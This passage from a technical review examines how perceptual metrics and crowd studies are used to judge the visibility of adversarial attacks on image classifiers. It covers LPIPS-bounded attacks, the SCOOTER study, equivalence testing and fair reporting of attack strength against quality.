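Anchored training, Gushchin and colleagues' own method, does much better. It leaves half of each training batch unattacked as anchors, and penalises the metric when an attacked image's score passes the score of the anchor just above or below it in the human ratings. This avoids guessing a new rating for the attacked image, but assumes that the attack hardly changes how the image looks. Even so, an SROCC of about 0.6 is far below the 0.885 that PSNR reaches on APSD, although the two figures come from different images. None of these results involve human ratings of adversarial examples, so they show that the metrics became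 harder to manipulate, but not whether they became better at measuring the quality of adversarial examples.

### LPIPS as a perturbation budget

Laidlaw and colleagues went beyond scoring attacks with LPIPS and used it as the perturbation budget. They developed two attacks that search for an image the classifier gets wrong while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original below a cap.

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) works like PGD, but each step has a fixed length in LPIPS instead of in pixel values, and a correction brings the image back whenever it exceeds the cap. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) instead maximises

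L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where L is large when the classifier is confidently wrong, d is the LPIPS distance and ε is the cap. The penalty is zero inside the cap and grows outside it. If the result ends up outside, LPA makes λ ten times larger and tries again. After five rounds, it pulls any image that is still outside back to the cap.

A budget of this kind is only as good as its metric, so the study tested the metric on people. Online workers saw two images for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the images were the same. The study collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Workers called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

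Across attacks and strengths, average LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with the share of workers who saw a difference. L2 did worse than even an LPIPS built on an untrained network. This is good evidence that LPIPS puts noise, warping and recolouring on roughly the same scale. But these are averages over many images, so errors on single images largely cancel out.

The table gives some of the results. Each success rate is against a network trained to resist that particular attack.

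| Attack | Cap | Workers who saw a difference | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4 out of 255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 1,200 | 12% | 59.0% |
| Recolouring | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

The LPIPS attacks succeed more often than the others at about the same visibility to people. This comparison is sound because it uses the workers' judgments of visibility rather than LPIPS.

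The last three rows also show what optimising against a metric can do. Workers noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD at the same LPIPS cap, and LPA was more visible at a cap of 0.25 than PPGD at 0.5. PPGD may have stayed further below the cap, or LPA may be better at finding changes that LPIPS underrates. Either way, a paper that reported only "LPIPS of at most 0.5" for both attacks would have hidden a threefold difference in how often people noticed them.

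The stronger argument for the approach comes from defence. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers on LPIPS-bounded attacks and then tested them on five other kinds of attack (L∞, L2, warping, recolouring and an attack on JPEG compression). On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their best classifier was right on 32.5% of images under all five, although it had trained on none of them. Training on L2 attacks gave 12.3%, and training on L∞ attacks gave 0.5%. Accuracy on clean images was slightly lower than with L2 training (72.6% against 75.3%). LPIPS can be useful here without measuring perceptual similarity perfectly, because training needs only a budget that covers many kinds of change at once.

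Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked such classifiers again, this time with R-LPIPS as the budget. On CIFAR-10, one classifier's accuracy fell from 9.8% under LPA to 0.2% under the R-LPIPS version, and from 26.6% to 4.3% for PPGD. They conclude that the defence breaks easily. However, they capped both metrics at 0.5, and R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS for the same change, at least on the images where they compared the two. The same cap may therefore allow a larger change. They judged by eye that the new changes were invisible, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from a better attack and how much from a looser budget.

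### Do not grade an attack by the metric it optimised

Researchers measure how well a metric correlates with viewers' judgments on images chosen without regard to the metric. An attack that optimises the metric searches through millions of possible changes for those with the best scores, and some of these score well because the metric is wrong about them. A more thorough search will find more of these errors, so the correlation measured beforehand is a poor guide to how viewers will judge the attack's images.

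An attack optimised against a metric should not be graded by that metric. If an attack limits LPIPS, its low LPIPS score only reflects the limit chosen for the attack. The same goes for SSIM when an attack holds it above a minimum, and for PSNR when an attack caps L2.

The rule still permits some uses of learned metrics. For example, Dai and colleagues' penalty discourages an attack from pushing pixel values to the limit and doesn't use LPIPS, so the fall in LPIPS that followed is fair evidence of better images. The rule also permits comparing classifiers under the same LPIPS cap, which tests whether a defence holds within a stated set of changes.

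Switching to another learned metric only partly solves the problem, because a third of the rankings that Ghildyal and Liu flipped on LPIPS also flipped on DISTS. Dai and colleagues cite this kind of vulnerability as one reason to report nine quality measures instead of one, which helps if the measures work in different ways. Liu and colleagues recommend using a simple formula to make the adversarial examples and a learned metric to judge them. This avoids judging an attack by the metric it optimised, but it still relies on the learned metric having been trained on similar damage. For an attack that optimises a learned metric, the safest check is to show the images to people, as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

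## Crowd studies that ask whether an image looks altered

Someone who comes across an attacked image on a website doesn't see the original, and can judge only whether the image looks like an ordinary photograph. The laboratory viewers had the original beside it and graded the difference. These judgements can conflict for recolouring attacks, since an image with visibly changed colours may still look natural. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues built *SCOOTER*, a crowd study published in 2025 and revised in 2026, to measure how real the images from unrestricted attacks look to people who never see the originals.

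### How the study worked

Fazlija and colleagues recruited 346 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person judged one attack. Three of the six attacks recolour photographs: SemanticAdv, cAdv (which feeds misleading colour hints to a program that adds colour to pictures) and Natural Color Fool (NCF). The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models.

Participants first had to read the digits in five colour-vision test images without a mistake, since a colour-blind viewer would miss many recolourings. They then had to pick the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these pairs by hand to avoid favouring any attack. They also excluded anyone who failed two of the six attention checks in the main task. For SemanticAdv, 128 people started, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the pairs, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped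 out for other reasons, which left 74.

In the main task, participants saw 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered ones in random order, one at a time. They rated each from -2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". They spent an average of six to eight seconds on each image.

The advertisement for participants asked "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the instructions showed examples of odd colours, noise and over-sharp edges, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. The ratings are therefore a better guide to what people notice when they inspect an image for tampering than when they scroll past it.

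Ratings of untouched photographs matter as much as ratings of altered ones, because suspicious viewers see damage that isn't there. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), 72 people rated visible flaws in face images, and 7.4% of their ratings for untouched originals fell in the worst two of five grades. In SCOOTER, untouched photographs averaged 0.87, a little below the score for "probably real".

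Fazlija and colleagues chose a classifier that is hard to fool, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 4/255. They started from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, kept those the network labels correctly with the highest confidence, and removed any with watermarks, filters or other signs of editing, which left 2,966.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If viewers rate altered images slightly lower than real ones and an ordinary significance test gives p = 0.21, this does not show that people can't tell them apart. The test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A study with few viewers will seldom provide enough evidence to reject it, so an attack can appear invisible just because the study was small.

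An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that counts as negligible, then assumes that the true difference is larger than that and tries to refute the assumption. SCOOTER uses a margin of 0.2 rating points. Write Δ for the mean rating of real images minus the mean rating of altered ones, and SE for the standard error of Δ, which measures its uncertainty. The procedure runs two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. With a large sample and a 5% significance level, the images count as equivalent only if

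(Δ + 0.2) / SE > 1.645 and (0.2 − Δ) / SE > 1.645

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for Δ to lie between -0.2 and 0.2. Here are four invented studies:

| Δ | SE | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | Not significant (p = 0.21) | -0.16 to 1.16 | Not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Not significant (p = 0.32) | -0.03 to 0.13 | Yes |
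| 0.10 | 0.04 | Significant (p = 0.01) | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes |
| 1.10 | 0.11 | Significant (p < 0.001) | 0.92 to 1.28 | No |

The ordinary test does not distinguish between the top two rows, although one study is too small to support a conclusion. In the third row, the test finds a real difference that is too small to matter.

Fazlija and colleagues derived the 0.2 margin by redrawing groups of 50 participants from the three recolouring studies, 50 million times for each attack. The average rating of the real photographs never moved more than about 0.2 from its original value. The margin therefore describes how much a rating can shift depending on who is recruited, not how much visible alteration is acceptable. An attack can stay within it and still produce an obviously altered image. If 14 of 15 altered images looked exactly like real photographs and everyone rated the other one "definitely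 modified", Δ would be about 0.19.

### All the attacks failed

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | -0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SemanticAdv | 14% | -1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 43% | -1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | -1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 31% | -1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | -1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

The smallest difference is more than five times the margin. In the equivalence test, the p-value against the upper limit was 1.000 for all six attacks, so a test of whether Δ exceeds 0.2 would give a p-value below 0.001. This is clear evidence that viewers could distinguish the images, which failing an equivalence test doesn't show by itself.

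Of the six attacks, the one with the highest success rate got the lowest mean rating for its altered images, and the one with the lowest success rate got the highest. The Spearman rank correlation (SROCC) between success rate and mean rating was -0.83, although six attacks are too few to establish a general rule. The newest methods did not always get better ratings. SemanticAdv only shifts hue and saturation, yet its images were rated higher than those of every attack except AdvPP.

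The order of SemanticAdv and ACA depends on whether one compares the ratings of altered images or the gaps between those ratings and the ratings of real images. Viewers in the AdvPP and ACA studies rated real photographs lower than most other groups did and took about two seconds longer per image. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a sign that the altered images were harder to spot and made people doubt every image. Different people rated each attack, so chance differences between the groups may also have contributed.

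The ratings cover only images that fooled the hardened network, which left 241 for AdvPP. Attacking such a network probably requires more visible changes, and Fazlija and colleagues noticed that NCF and cAdv looked less subtle than in the papers that introduced them. DiffAttack worked at 224 × 224 pixels and AdvPP at 256 × 256, while the real photographs kept their original dimensions. If the study page displayed the images at these sizes, some viewers may also have learned to recognise altered images by their size instead of by visible alterations.

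A seventh study tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack designed to transfer between networks. It fooled the hardened network on only 108 images (3.6%), which had a mean rating of -0.52, the same as AdvPP's, and a Δ of 1.01. The attack also failed the equivalence test, but its published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2. Passing with a margin of 0.2 requires a standard error below about 0.12, so even a measured difference of zero would have failed. A flawless attack would probably produce more consistent ratings, but anyone hoping to pass should check the study's precision beforehand.

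### Metrics that preferred the worst-looking attack

Many papers on unrestricted attacks report the Fréchet distance, usually in a version called FID. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and the distance measures how far apart two sets of images are in the average and spread of those features. It doesn't compare altered images with their originals. The table lists the attacks from best to worst according to human viewers, with each attack's Fréchet distance, average score on TOPIQ (a learned metric that does compare each image with its original) and average rating from GPT-4o on the same scale the viewers used.

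| Attack | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | TOPIQ (higher is better) | GPT-4o's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1,865 | 0.359 | 0.50 |
| SemanticAdv | 1,329 | 0.458 | -0.91 |
| ACA | 793 | 0.278 | -0.63 |
| DiffAttack | 696 | 0.391 | -1.51 |
| cAdv | 548 | 0.299 | -1.41 |
| NCF | 147 | 0.346 | -1.50 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in the reverse of the human order (an SROCC of -1). A combined score from eight measures, most of which compare whole sets of images, also ranks NCF first by a wide margin.

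The number of images is a likely reason. NCF succeeded on about 2,700 of the 2,966 photographs, so its set shows nearly the same subjects as the real one. AdvPP's 241 images cover only a fraction of those subjects, and their statistics would differ from the full set's even if the images were unaltered. Dai and colleagues also warn that FID is sensitive to sample size when adversarial sets are small. Attacks thus get better scores for succeeding more often, and in this study the more successful attacks were usually more visible. Comparing each attacked set only with its own originals would remove much of this effect.

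TOPIQ's averages match the human order better, with an SROCC of 0.37, but it gives the best-looking and worst-looking attacks nearly the same score.

GPT-4o reached 0.77 when Fazlija and colleagues gave it instructions based on those for participants and showed it one image at a time. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the altered images from SemanticAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, and positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs. It caught only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to detect. Newer models have since superseded GPT-4o, and these figures are weak evidence of what those models would catch. The check cost less than $5 per attack at June 2025 prices, against about $293 for a crowd study.

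### Fifteen metrics, image by image

Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether full-reference metrics can predict which images from a given attack look more real to viewers. They averaged the ratings for each altered image and computed the SROCC between these averages and each of 15 metrics: PSNR, SSIM, MS-SSIM, CW-SSIM, FSIM, VSI, MAD, GMSD, VIF, NLPD, LPIPS, AHIQ, WaDIQaM, PieAPP and TOPIQ. In the table below, a positive value means that the metric's ranking of the images agrees with the viewers' ranking.

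| Attack | Ratings per image | TOPIQ | Best of the 15 | Worst of the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.097 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | CW-SSIM, -0.156 |
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | 0.459 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | -0.057 | PieAPP, 0.169 | VIF, -0.087 |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.135 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.267 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| NCF | 1.7 | 0.127 | PSNR, 0.149 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |

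TOPIQ was the best metric for four of the six attacks but exceeded 0.3 only for SemanticAdv. For AdvPP, even the best metric's value is within the range that chance would produce with 241 images. Neither VSI, which was built for salient regions, nor MAD, which was built for faint damage, was the best metric for any attack. In the laboratory studies, PSNR alone reached 0.958 and 0.885.

### Why laboratories found much closer agreement

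The crowd study differs from the laboratory studies in the question asked, the kinds of alteration, the number of ratings per image and how the correlations were computed.

Averages of one or two ratings are noisy, and noise in the ratings lowers the correlation of any metric, however good it is. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which describes a prototype of SCOOTER, had planned at least ten ratings per image. If a share r of the variation in single ratings comes from the images themselves, and each image has k ratings, the highest correlation that a perfect metric could expect is roughly

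√( k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r) )

Assuming r is 0.25, this gives limits of 0.60 for NCF and 0.88 for AdvPP. If r were only 0.1, the limit for AdvPP would still be 0.73, but no metric reached a correlation of 0.1. AdvPP and SemanticAdv both have about ten ratings per image, but TOPIQ's correlation is nearly five times as high for SemanticAdv. A shortage of ratings therefore can't fully explain AdvPP's low correlations, unless viewers hardly agreed about which AdvPP images looked altered. The published ratings could be used to measure this agreement, by splitting each image's viewers into two groups and correlating the groups' average ratings.

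The same noise weakens one of SCOOTER's secondary results. Fazlija and colleagues tested the altered images on four other classifiers and found almost no correlation between how real an image looked and how many of them it fooled. They concluded that fooling people and fooling several networks are largely separate goals. But noisy ratings push correlations towards zero, so the true correlation may be stronger than the one they measured.

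How the correlations are computed also matters. Fezza and colleagues pooled six attacks at five strengths, from invisible to very annoying. Fazlija and colleagues ran each attack at one setting and computed a separate correlation for each. The range of damage within one attack is much narrower, which by itself lowers correlations. NCF's images averaged -1.69, so close to the bottom of the scale that their ratings had little room to differ. But the separate correlations don't have to be tiny, as SemanticAdv shows, and comparing the attacks' averages raises TOPIQ's correlation only to 0.37. Pooling the published ratings of all the altered images would give a fairer comparison, though a different group of viewers rated each attack's images.

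The question put to viewers may matter most. SCOOTER's viewers never saw the original image, whereas a full-reference metric measures the distance from it. Someone who rates a photograph taken under yellow indoor light as "probably modified" may be reacting to the lighting rather than the attack. A diffusion model can also redraw a scene convincingly and still end up far from the original. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* includes an extreme case, NatADiff, which generates images from a class label alone, so comparing one with a "clean" image means comparing two different pictures of the same kind of object.

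In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023), which introduced AdvPP, annotators saw each original beside its altered version and picked the one they thought a computer had modified. They chose wrongly 2.6% of the time for NCF, 16.9% for cAdv and 25% to 31% for AdvPP, depending on its strength. For an undetectable attack, they would choose wrongly 50% of the time. The three attacks rank in the same order as in SCOOTER, even though these annotators could see the original.

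Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, had five annotators compare each original image with its altered version and say whether both showed the same item. The annotators said yes for 80% of images from a diffusion version of AdvPP, 76% from DiffAttack, 28% from ACA and 19% from NCF. SCOOTER's viewers reversed the order of two of these, putting ACA ahead of DiffAttack. This reversal fits Fazlija and colleagues' descriptions of the images: ACA produces an essentially new picture that only vaguely resembles the original, while DiffAttack mostly keeps the scene but leaves unnaturally smooth textures. But the studies used different photographs and settings, so the difference in questions may not explain the entire reversal.

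No-reference metrics are closer to the task SCOOTER's viewers had, and they give some further support to its ranking. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues scored the same four attacks with seven of these metrics, and NCF came last on all seven. On four of them, the order matched SCOOTER's, with AdvPP first, then ACA, DiffAttack and NCF. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) reports five no-reference metrics on which NCF also scores worse than DiffAttack and ACA, but which of those two is better depends on the metric. These scores are averages for whole attacks, and such metrics may still be poor at ranking single images.

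SCOOTER's data can't separate the effect of the question from that of the alterations, because every viewer answered the "real or modified" question and every altered image came from an attack that wasn't held to a small norm budget. The laboratory studies used mostly noise-like attacks and always showed the original. Separating the two effects would require a study that varies both, for example by showing some viewers SCOOTER's images beside their originals and others laboratory noise on its own. Zhao and colleagues came close by showing norm-bounded noise without the original, but they measured how often viewers flagged it, not whether metrics predicted which images they would flag. SCOOTER's existing ratings allow a partial check. Viewers rated the 2,966 untouched photographs nearly six times each on average, so subtracting each original's rating from that of its altered version would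 remove some of the effect of photographs that already look odd.

### A crowd that saw the original

An earlier study suggests that crowds can give stable ratings of very faint damage. In *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that detect manipulated faces. They collected 39,680 scores from 775 people, who saw a clean face beside an altered one on a web page and graded the loss of quality from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning the least loss. Each of the four conditions had 300 pairs, so each pair received about 33 scores. As in laboratory studies, raters judged whether the image had got worse, which is a different question from SCOOTER's.

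One attack condition computed a separate perturbation for each image, and the other used a single universal pattern that fools the network on most images. The remaining conditions were random noise and a control in which people compared the clean face with itself.

| Condition | Root-mean-square change (steps out of 255) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean face beside itself | 0 | 4.49 |
| Random noise | 2.17 | 4.39 |
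| Universal pattern | 2.05 to 2.16 | 4.21 |
| Perturbation made for each image | 1.27 to 1.50 | 3.45 |

The perturbations made for each image had the smallest pixel error but by far the lowest score. Their PSNR would be about 3.5 dB higher than that of the universal patterns. People rated them a full grade below the control, although the attack could change each pixel value by at most 2.5 steps.

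Identical pairs scored only 4.49 out of 5, so people often reported damage where there was none. The universal pattern's 4.21 should therefore be compared with 4.49, which makes the loss 0.28 rather than 0.79. Huang and colleagues call that pattern "visually negligible", but they didn't run an equivalence test. With a margin of 0.2 on this scale, the pattern would fail such a test, while random noise would probably pass. SCOOTER's scale measures something different, so its margin doesn't simply carry over, but a claim of negligible damage needs some margin chosen in advance.

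Huang and colleagues attribute the low score to "local but condensed distortions", noise packed into small areas of the face, which an average over all pixels understates. They didn't test this by spreading the same noise more widely, so the shape of the noise or its placement on smooth skin could also be responsible. They advise designers of such attacks to add a constraint that keeps the changes locally smooth.

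## Reporting strength and quality together

Readers can compare two attacks only if the success rates and quality scores come from the same images at the same settings, and most papers don't report both this way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, found that papers often describe their attacks as stealthy but rarely measure stealth. They name two papers that used human evaluators and three that measured how similar the attacked images were to the clean ones. They don't say how many papers they checked, so their summary, "very few", is an impression. They then tested 20 attacks, collecting more than 30,000 annotations, and found that most of the attacks made changes people could see.

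Transfer attacks have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues criticised the reliance on one fixed L∞ cap and recommend measuring stealth in several ways. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a later review and benchmark of transfer attacks, still gives success rate as its evaluation metric. An early exception was *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019), which held three attacks to an L∞ limit and also used SSIM in the final evaluation. By 2025, the survey by Guo and colleagues listed imperceptibility beside success and transferability as a standard part of evaluation, usually measured by PSNR, SSIM, FID and LPIPS.

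Reporting a quality score beside the success rate helps, but the two numbers can still mislead, depending on how the paper arranges them and which images it includes in the averages.

### Three layouts for the same results

Suppose attacks A and B each run at four L∞ caps on the same 1,000 photographs, and viewers rate every altered image from 1 to 5, where 5 means the change is imperceptible.

| L∞ cap | A: success | A: mean rating | B: success | B: mean rating |
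|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4.8 | 10% | 4.7 |
| 4 | 40% | 4.5 | 25% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 50% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| 16 | 60% | 2.8 | 85% | 3.2 |

One layout compares quality at a fixed success rate. Both attacks can reach 60% success, A with a cap of 16 and B with a cap of 8. A's images then average 2.8 for quality and B's average 4.0, so B produces much better images at the same success rate.

Dai and colleagues made this kind of comparison at a success rate of about 50%. MI-FGSM needed a cap of 22 to reach that rate, while the stronger attack MDCSMEF needed only 6. In another test, at about 63%, three attacks designed to be stealthy had LPIPS values of 0.156, 0.162 and 0.320, while OPS combined with Dai and colleagues' own penalty had 0.042. OPS is not designed to be stealthy, but it is strong enough to reach 63% with a small change. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) made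 the same kind of comparison with human judges. Its 35 participants viewed images based on 80 photographs, attacked with BIM and with a variant designed around human vision, at settings where both attacks reliably succeeded.

Another layout compares success rates at a fixed quality. At a mean rating of 4.5, A fools the network on 40% of images and B on 25%, so now A is better.

In the results of Zhao and colleagues, DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step of the attack, has almost the same quality as PGD at a cap of 16 on three measures, with a PSNR of 28.0 dB against 28.1, an SSIM of 0.713 against 0.714 and an LPIPS of 0.176 against 0.175. Averaged over four unseen networks, DI succeeds on 76% of images and PGD on 54%. Their FID scores differ much more, at 66 for DI and 34 for PGD (lower is better). An attack that transfers well probably disturbs the network features used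 to compute FID more, so part of the gap may reflect DI's strength rather than visible damage.

The third layout plots the whole trade-off, with success on one axis, quality on the other, and one curve for each attack. In the invented data, straight lines between the measured points cross at a success rate of about 44% and a rating of 4.2. A has the better images below that rate and B above it. The first two layouts disagreed because they showed the attacks on different sides of the crossing. A paper that used only a cap of 16 would report that B does better on both measures, and one that used only a cap of 4 would report that A succeeds more often at equal quality. Both reports would be accurate, but a reader could not learn from either one which attack to worry about.

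Sometimes the curves don't cross. If A had succeeded on only 5% and 15% of images at the two smallest caps, B would have had better images at every success rate that both attacks reach. In that case, B Pareto-dominates A, and the choice of layout doesn't matter. Dai and colleagues report roughly this pattern for strong transfer attacks compared with PGD.

With 1,000 images, a measured success rate of 44% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the quality ratings add their own uncertainty. Close to where two attacks' curves cross, a plot therefore can't reliably show which attack is ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues plotted success against the share of viewers who noticed a difference, which is the best quality axis used so far. But they tested each attack at only three strengths. They also tested each one against its own hardened classifier, so their plot compares pairs of attack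 and defence more than it compares attacks.

### Averages over successful images

Many papers compute quality only on the images that fooled the network, presumably because a failed attack isn't an adversarial example. This favours attacks that succeed only on easy images, those close to the border between two labels.

Take 100 photographs, 50 easy and 50 hard, and two more invented attacks.

| | Attack C | Attack D |
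|---|---|---|
| 50 easy images | All fooled, mean rating 4.5 | All fooled, mean rating 4.6 |
| 50 hard images | None fooled, mean rating 3.2 | All fooled, mean rating 3.6 |
| Mean rating over successes | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Mean rating over all 100 images | 3.85 | 4.1 |
| Mean rating over images that both fooled | 4.5 | 4.6 |

D produces better images than C in both groups and fools the network twice as often. C still has the better average quality over successes, because only D's average includes the hard images.

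In *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023) ran 222 attack configurations on 100 small photographs and kept only the 18,062 images that fooled the classifier, so the success rate in their set is 100% by construction. This filtering was reasonable for studying whether attack-detection programs would catch the images, but it rules out using the set to compare the attacks' quality fairly. *SCOOTER*'s ratings also cover only successful images.

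The remedy is to score every attack on the same images. Zhao and colleagues chose 5,000 photographs that all four of their convolutional networks labelled correctly. Those photographs may be easier or harder to attack than average, but they are the same for every attack.

Researchers still have to decide how to handle failures. The simplest choice is to score each failed attempt as the attack left it, as in the fourth row of the table. Some attacks return the original image when they fail, which inflates their average quality. If C did this, its 50 failures would each rate 5 and its average would rise to 4.75. An attack that never worked would get a perfect quality score. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) returns the clean image when its attack fails. That makes its estimate of the attack's strength cautious, but each untouched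 image would also lower the average LPIPS.

Averaging only over the images on which every attack succeeded avoids this problem, but the set shrinks as attacks are added. With *SCOOTER*'s attacks, the set could contain at most 241 of the 2,966 photographs, and those would mostly be the easiest to attack.

A cleaner option is to count an image as a success only if it fools the network and reaches a minimum quality, and to divide by all the images, so that failures and low-quality images that fool the network both count against the attack. Rozsa and colleagues did this when they set minimum PASS values. If every image had its group's mean rating, C and D would both score 50% at a minimum rating of 4. At a minimum of 3.5, C would still score 50% and D would score 100%.

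All of these calculations need one record per image. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli built such a table in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), this time including the failures. Each row records 12 distances between the altered image and its original, whether the image fooled the classifier, and whether each of two detectors caught it, which is enough to compute any of the averages above. They had hoped to use the distances to group attacks, so that people testing a defence could try one attack per group, but the distances didn't group attacks reliably.

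### What does an LPIPS of 0.07 look like?

Few readers know whether an LPIPS of 0.07 is good, so it helps to score some harmless edits with the same program for comparison. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this for an attack, with a cap of 8/255, that changes how confident a model is in its answers to questions about images without changing the answers.

| Change to the image | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG compression | 0.006 |
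| The attack | 0.067 |
| Cropping by two pixels | 0.074 |

The attack's LPIPS score is eleven times worse than the compression's and slightly better than the crop's. LPIPS compares features at matching positions, so a two-pixel crop raises the score even though the shifted picture doesn't look damaged. Noise with the same LPIPS may be plainly visible, so the attack could still be more visible than the crop. The compression is the stricter comparison. Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't claim that their attack is invisible, and these numbers wouldn't support that claim.

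An edit can also score well and still degrade the image. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) plots detector performance against LPIPS for an attack and for JPEG compression, blur and noise. JPEG had lower LPIPS values despite introducing significant artifacts. At an epsilon of 3, two versions of the study's attack damage the detector equally, but their LPIPS values are about 0.24 and 0.38. SSIM is about 0.96 for both, so reporting only SSIM would have hidden the difference.

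*RAID*, the benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports quality at each of its caps. It measures an attack's strength as the percentage by which the attack lowers a detector's AUROC, a score for how reliably the detector rates generated images above real ones. The table averages this percentage over nine detectors that the researchers did not use to compute the attack.

| L∞ cap | Average loss of AUROC | LPIPS (mean ± standard deviation) | SSIM (mean ± standard deviation) |
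|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 23% | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 31% | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 41% | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

The paper treats a lower LPIPS as evidence of lower measured distortion, but not as evidence of invisibility at any cap. The standard deviations are also useful because they show how much quality varies between images at the same cap. At a cap of 16, an image one standard deviation better than average has an LPIPS of 0.11, close to the average at a cap of 8, while an image one standard deviation worse has an LPIPS of 0.37, close to the average at a cap of 32.

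At that cap, RAID's LPIPS is 0.24, the same as for one version of the attack in the JPEG comparison, but RAID's SSIM is 0.63 and the other attack's is 0.96. Different images, sizes or versions of the metric could explain this. Whatever the cause, one team's scores for harmless edits can't calibrate another team's results, so each paper needs to score its own harmless edits.

Random noise is also a useful control for strength. In a separate test with RAID's method, noise within the same caps lowered AUROC by 10% to 16%, while the attack lowered it by 65% to 87%. If noise had lowered it nearly as much, the attack would have been little better than degrading the image at random.

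### Many metrics, and the temptation to pick one

Dai and colleagues report their nine quality indices separately and don't combine them into a single score. Separate reporting can tempt an author to emphasise the indices that favour their own attack. If two attacks were equal and each index independently favoured one or the other at random, the chance that at least one of the nine would favour the author's attack would be 1 − 1/2⁹, or 99.8%. Real indices are correlated, so the true figure is lower.

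In their table, OPS has the best score of the seven unmodified attacks on NIQE, a no-reference metric. But it has the worst MS-SSIM, DISTS, TOPIQ and FID, and the worst score on an index that compares coarse versions of the two images. An author who wanted to promote OPS could truthfully report only its NIQE score.

*Hide and Seek* compares nine evasion attacks in one table. SmoothFool, which makes smooth perturbations, has the worst average mean squared error but the third-best average PSNR, even though the two measures always put any two images of the same size in the same order. It also has the third-best SSIM but the worst MS-SSIM. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that some metrics can guide attack designers, but that a significant gap remains between measured quality and what people notice.

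The best reply to the objection is to name one main metric before running the experiment and report the others as secondary. This takes no extra work and leaves the author one chance at a favorable result instead of nine. But an author who has read earlier papers may already know which metric scores smooth perturbations too favorably, and a metric named in advance can still be the wrong one for the damage in question. So the author should also justify the choice, ideally with evidence that the metric agrees with viewers' judgments on the same kind of attack.

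Naming the metric doesn't help if the author also tunes the attack on it. Dai and colleagues' penalty has a strength setting, which they chose separately for each of the seven attacks to get the best quality metrics on the same 1,000 images they used for the final results. Their reported gains are therefore somewhat optimistic. I doubt this explains most of the improvement, since a wide range of settings worked for the attack they examined in detail, and the penalty improved 62 of the 63 combinations of attack and index. The choice of index hardly matters when nearly all of them improve, so the objection is strongest when the indices disagree.

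### A procedure

The evidence supports something like the following. Most of it is cheap, because the attack has to run anyway.

1. Say who is supposed to miss the change. If it is an inspector with the original, viewers should see both images. If it is someone browsing a website, they should see one image at a time.

2. Name the main metric, and the success rate or quality level for the headline comparison, before running anything. None of the attacks should have optimised that metric.

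3. Choose one set of images that the target network labels correctly, and keep a separate set for tuning.

4. Give the attacks equal computing effort. Zhao and colleagues found that an attack called VT, which averages over 20 copies of the image at each step, beat DI with one copy by 68.6% to 65.4%. With 20 copies each, DI won by 76.5% to 68.6%.

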